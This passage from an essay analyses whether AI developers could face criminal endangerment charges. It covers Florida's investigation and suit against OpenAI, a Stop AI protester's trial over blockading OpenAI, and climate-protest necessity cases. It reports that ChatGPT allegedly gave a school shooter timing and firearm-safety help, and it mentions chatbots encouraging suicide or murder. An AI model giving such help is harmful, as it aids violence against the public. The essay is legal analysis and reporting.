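A prosecutor would find the hardest element to prove is that a particular company's conduct in 2023 created a substantial risk. Suppose the AI Impacts survey's 5% median were the true chance of everyone dying, spread evenly over 100 large training runs by all developers. Each run would carry a 0.05% risk, or four million expected deaths. A jury that weighed severity as the Colorado court did might call that substantial. But the prosecutor would have no evidence for the even split, and would have to prove substantial risk beyond reasonable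 doubt with a survey estimate.

Misuse is a more promising basis for a charge, because a prosecutor could test whether a model helped a would-be poisoner. But the published tests of whether GPT-4 could help with weapons or copy itself would mostly have favoured the defence.

A company could justify the risk by citing the benefits it expected, such as new medicines, and most researchers' optimism about the long run. A prosecutor would reply that the public, unlike a surgeon's patient, was never asked to agree to the risk. Anthropic's defence would be closer to the surgeon's, since it argued that useful safety research required building large models. That argument is weaker for a company whose main purpose was profit, though businesses may legally take some risks for profit.

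Expert agreement matters most in deciding whether a company grossly deviated from law-abiding conduct. Governments met the leading companies at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and did not order them to stop, and researchers were divided on the pace of progress, so training a large model with the usual tests was not an obvious departure from accepted behaviour. But most researchers wanted more work on safety, so a company that skipped testing altogether or ignored an alarming result would have been much easier to convict.

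### The argument for prosecuting

The blog post that answered "yes and no" to whether building dangerous AI is already a crime still argues that a case could be won. It compares AI companies to a builder who uses poor materials for a bridge, suggesting that they too are doing a shoddy job on something people's lives depend on. It also compares an AI system to a dangerous pet that its owner has not properly restrained. A lawyer could also cite cases of chatbots encouraging suicide or murder to show that AI already contributes to deaths.

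The post predicts that such a case would be highly unusual, and reports that several people better informed than its author were pessimistic. The main difficulty is deciding how closely a company's conduct must resemble something that has killed before. If reckless driving in a car chase is a crime, so presumably is the same behaviour in a van, and perhaps in a boat. It is much less obvious whether the comparison extends to an untested AI model.

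Endangerment does not legally require an earlier death. But past deaths are the simplest way to prove that a danger is real, and people know from experience that badly built bridges can kill people. A court can also judge a bridge's builder against engineering standards for steel and concrete. There were no agreed standards of this kind for AGI in 2023.

The author thinks that a case could succeed if the facts about AI's dangers were widely acknowledged. Wider acknowledgement would make a company's denials less believable and its decision to continue look more like a gross deviation, but it would not show how much danger that one company had added. The post also describes a "lawsuit", but private citizens generally cannot bring criminal charges, so someone would have to persuade a prosecutor to bring the case.

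Prosecutors have charged a manufacturer over a dangerous design before. In 1980, an Indiana jury acquitted Ford of reckless homicide, even though the Ford Pinto's fuel system had a known weakness and three teenagers had died when their Pinto was hit from behind and caught fire.

### Florida's investigation of OpenAI

In April 2025, a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. WLRN's *Uthmeier launches investigation into ChatGPT for role in FSU school shooting* (2026) describes chat logs in which ChatGPT told the accused, Phoenix Ikner, when the student union would be busiest. The logs also reportedly show that, three minutes before the shooting began, ChatGPT told him how to release his shotgun's safety catch.

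A year later, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced that he was investigating OpenAI. His office initially declined to say whether the investigation was criminal or civil, but FOX 13 Tampa Bay's *Florida launches criminal investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* soon reported a criminal one. According to WPTV's *Florida AG opens OpenAI investigation after ChatGPT records surface in FSU shooting*, OpenAI replied that it had found an account it believed to be the suspect's and had given the police the information on its own initiative.

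Uthmeier sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026. His investigation was still under way on 8 September (Rohrer, *Uthmeier seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes in Florida*, 2026). That day he said he would push for criminal penalties for companies whose AI products aid or abet crimes (WFSU, *Florida's attorney general seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes*, 2026). Aiding a crime normally requires intending to help commit it, and a company selling a chatbot to the public will seldom intend that. Uthmeier may therefore have doubted that existing law was enough.

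Kveglis's *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development* (2026) reports that on 28 September the attorney general asked a judge to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing new models until it had added safety measures. WFSU's *Florida's Attorney General wants to stop OpenAI development* (2026) describes the request as part of the June lawsuit and still refers to criminal charges only as a possibility.

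Supporters of an endangerment case want to stop development, but Uthmeier was seeking to do so through a civil suit. Tim Kaye, a law professor at Stetson University, had suggested a civil route in April. He thought Florida, which had no AI regulations, could use public nuisance law to prevent future harm, as Arradondo reports in *Florida attorney general investigates OpenAI, claims ChatGPT assisted FSU mass shooter*. Under that law, a government can ask a court to stop an activity that unreasonably interferes with public health or safety, usually without proving that anyone consciously disregarded a risk.

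A shooting in Canada might be easier to use as evidence of recklessness. In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people at a school in British Columbia. WLRN reports that the killer had told ChatGPT about plans for the attack, and that OpenAI had banned the account the previous June without notifying the authorities. If OpenAI's staff had read and understood those plans, they would have known that a particular person was dangerous, which is far more specific than believing that AI can help criminals.

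### The blockade of OpenAI

Protesters have used the danger of AGI to defend their conduct. Stop AI, a group that wants a permanent ban on developing AGI, blocked OpenAI's offices in San Francisco several times in autumn 2024. Two members, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, expected to go on trial early in 2025, and Stop AI announced that they would plead necessity "because OpenAI is building something that could kill everyone". However, another member, Wynd Kaufmyn, was the first to stand trial in San Francisco.

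Necessity excuses someone who breaks the law to prevent something worse, such as a hiker who breaks into a cabin to survive a blizzard. Under California's standard jury instruction, defendants must show that it is more likely than not that:

- they acted in an emergency to prevent significant bodily harm or evil;
- they had no adequate legal alternative;
- they did not create a greater danger than the one they prevented;
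- they believed the act was necessary, and a reasonable person would have agreed;
- they had not substantially contributed to the emergency.

Expert opinion is most useful for showing that the harm would be serious and that a reasonable person could fear it. The defendant doesn't need most researchers to agree, since an ordinary person can reasonably take Hinton's and Bengio's warnings seriously. But the defendant must also reasonably believe that the act itself is necessary, and few AI researchers would say that locking one company's front door for an afternoon prevents extinction.

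The emergency is harder to show. In 2023, researchers gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027. That might justify urgent legislation, but courts usually look for a more immediate danger. A computer scientist also can't easily show that voting, lobbying and lawful protest would fail.

On 22 February 2025, Kaufmyn and other members of Stop AI chained and padlocked OpenAI's front door and sat down in front of it. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury convicts woman of trespassing and interfering with business after chaining doors*, police told them they could keep protesting on the public pavement a few feet away, but they refused to move. Prosecutors charged Kaufmyn, a retired engineering teacher, with four misdemeanours.

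Kaufmyn's lawyer, Rose Mishaan, planned to argue necessity and tried to call Altman as a witness, but a court quashed the subpoena, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*. Before the trial, Kaufmyn cited Altman's "lights out for all of us" remark. The remark could help explain why she was afraid, so she would not have needed to prove it right.

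Judge Michael Begert did allow Stuart Russell to testify as an expert for the defence. In June 2026, the jury nevertheless convicted Kaufmyn on all four counts. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reports that she was sentenced to 14 days in jail, of which she would serve seven, and ordered to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. Mishaan said that free-speech concerns had led Begert to dismiss the charge of interfering with a business, but later press reports still listed it.

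NDTV's *First AI Protester Sent To Jail Tells OpenAI, Anthropic And Meta* quotes David Krueger, an AI researcher who supported Kaufmyn, as saying that the jury rejected her necessity defence. IBTimes UK's *Regain Your Humanity* also reports that jurors rejected it. It is less clear whether Begert formally instructed them that they could acquit her on that ground. If he did, they could have rejected the defence without deciding whether AGI was dangerous, because she could have protested on the pavement. If he did not, they had no reason to decide that question. The verdict is therefore poor evidence of what 12 members of the public thought about the risk of extinction.

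Kaufmyn explained herself to Democracy Now! from jail in August, saying that AI might kill everyone and was already taking jobs and causing suicides and mass shootings. Those present harms fit the requirement of an emergency better than extinction does, but it is just as hard to argue that a locked door in San Francisco would prevent them.

Russell also testified that spring for Elon Musk, who accused OpenAI's leaders of betraying its charitable mission. NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* reports that the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, would not let him discuss extinction and said, "He can testify to the risks I've found credible." He could still tell jurors about discrimination, lost jobs and misinformation, according to WTOP's *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026).

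The subject of the two trials probably explains much of the difference. Kaufmyn's beliefs about the danger were central to her defence, whereas the jury in Musk's case had to decide whether OpenAI had broken its promises. But Gonzalez Rogers' remark suggests that she also doubted the extinction scenarios, and another judge with similar doubts might exclude them from an endangerment trial.

OpenAI had asked her to exclude Russell's testimony, calling him a "prominent AI doomer" and his views "speculative", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a "doomer" in court*. But what OpenAI's lawyers argued in 2026 is weak evidence of what Altman believed in 2023, when he and Russell signed the same statement on extinction.

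### Necessity pleas by climate protesters

The necessity defence has seldom won acquittals for climate protesters, even though they have a much stronger scientific consensus behind them. American judges have often refused to let jurors consider it because protesters could have used lawful means. *United States v. Schoon* (1991), a case about protest against American policy in El Salvador, went further. The federal appeals court for the western states held that people who break one law to protest against something else can never plead necessity, partly because they can always ask Congress to act. The ruling does not bind California's state courts, but Kaufmyn's blockade was the same kind of protest, since she did not object to the law against trespassing.

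Some state courts have been more willing to hear the defence. Ken Ward closed a valve on an oil pipeline in Washington State in 2016, and a jury convicted him of burglary after the judge barred him from arguing necessity. An appeals court overturned the conviction in 2019 because the judge should have let him make the argument. In Boston in 2018, a judge found 13 pipeline protesters not responsible because of necessity, but only after prosecutors had reduced the criminal charges to civil infractions. These decisions suggest that wider agreement among AI researchers might help a protester get the defence before a jury, but that the protester would still have to show that lawful methods were inadequate.

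English protesters have also relied on defences other than necessity. In 2008, a jury acquitted six Greenpeace activists of criminal damage to the Kingsnorth power station after the climate scientist James Hansen testified about global warming. The activists argued that they had a lawful excuse because they were trying to protect other property from climate change. In October 2023, two Just Stop Oil supporters sprayed orange paint on a historic building in Oxford. According to Just Stop Oil (2026), the judge in their case ruled out defences based on proportionality and on a belief that the owner would have consented, and said he could suspend their sentences if they pleaded guilty. Both received suspended sentences in September 2026.
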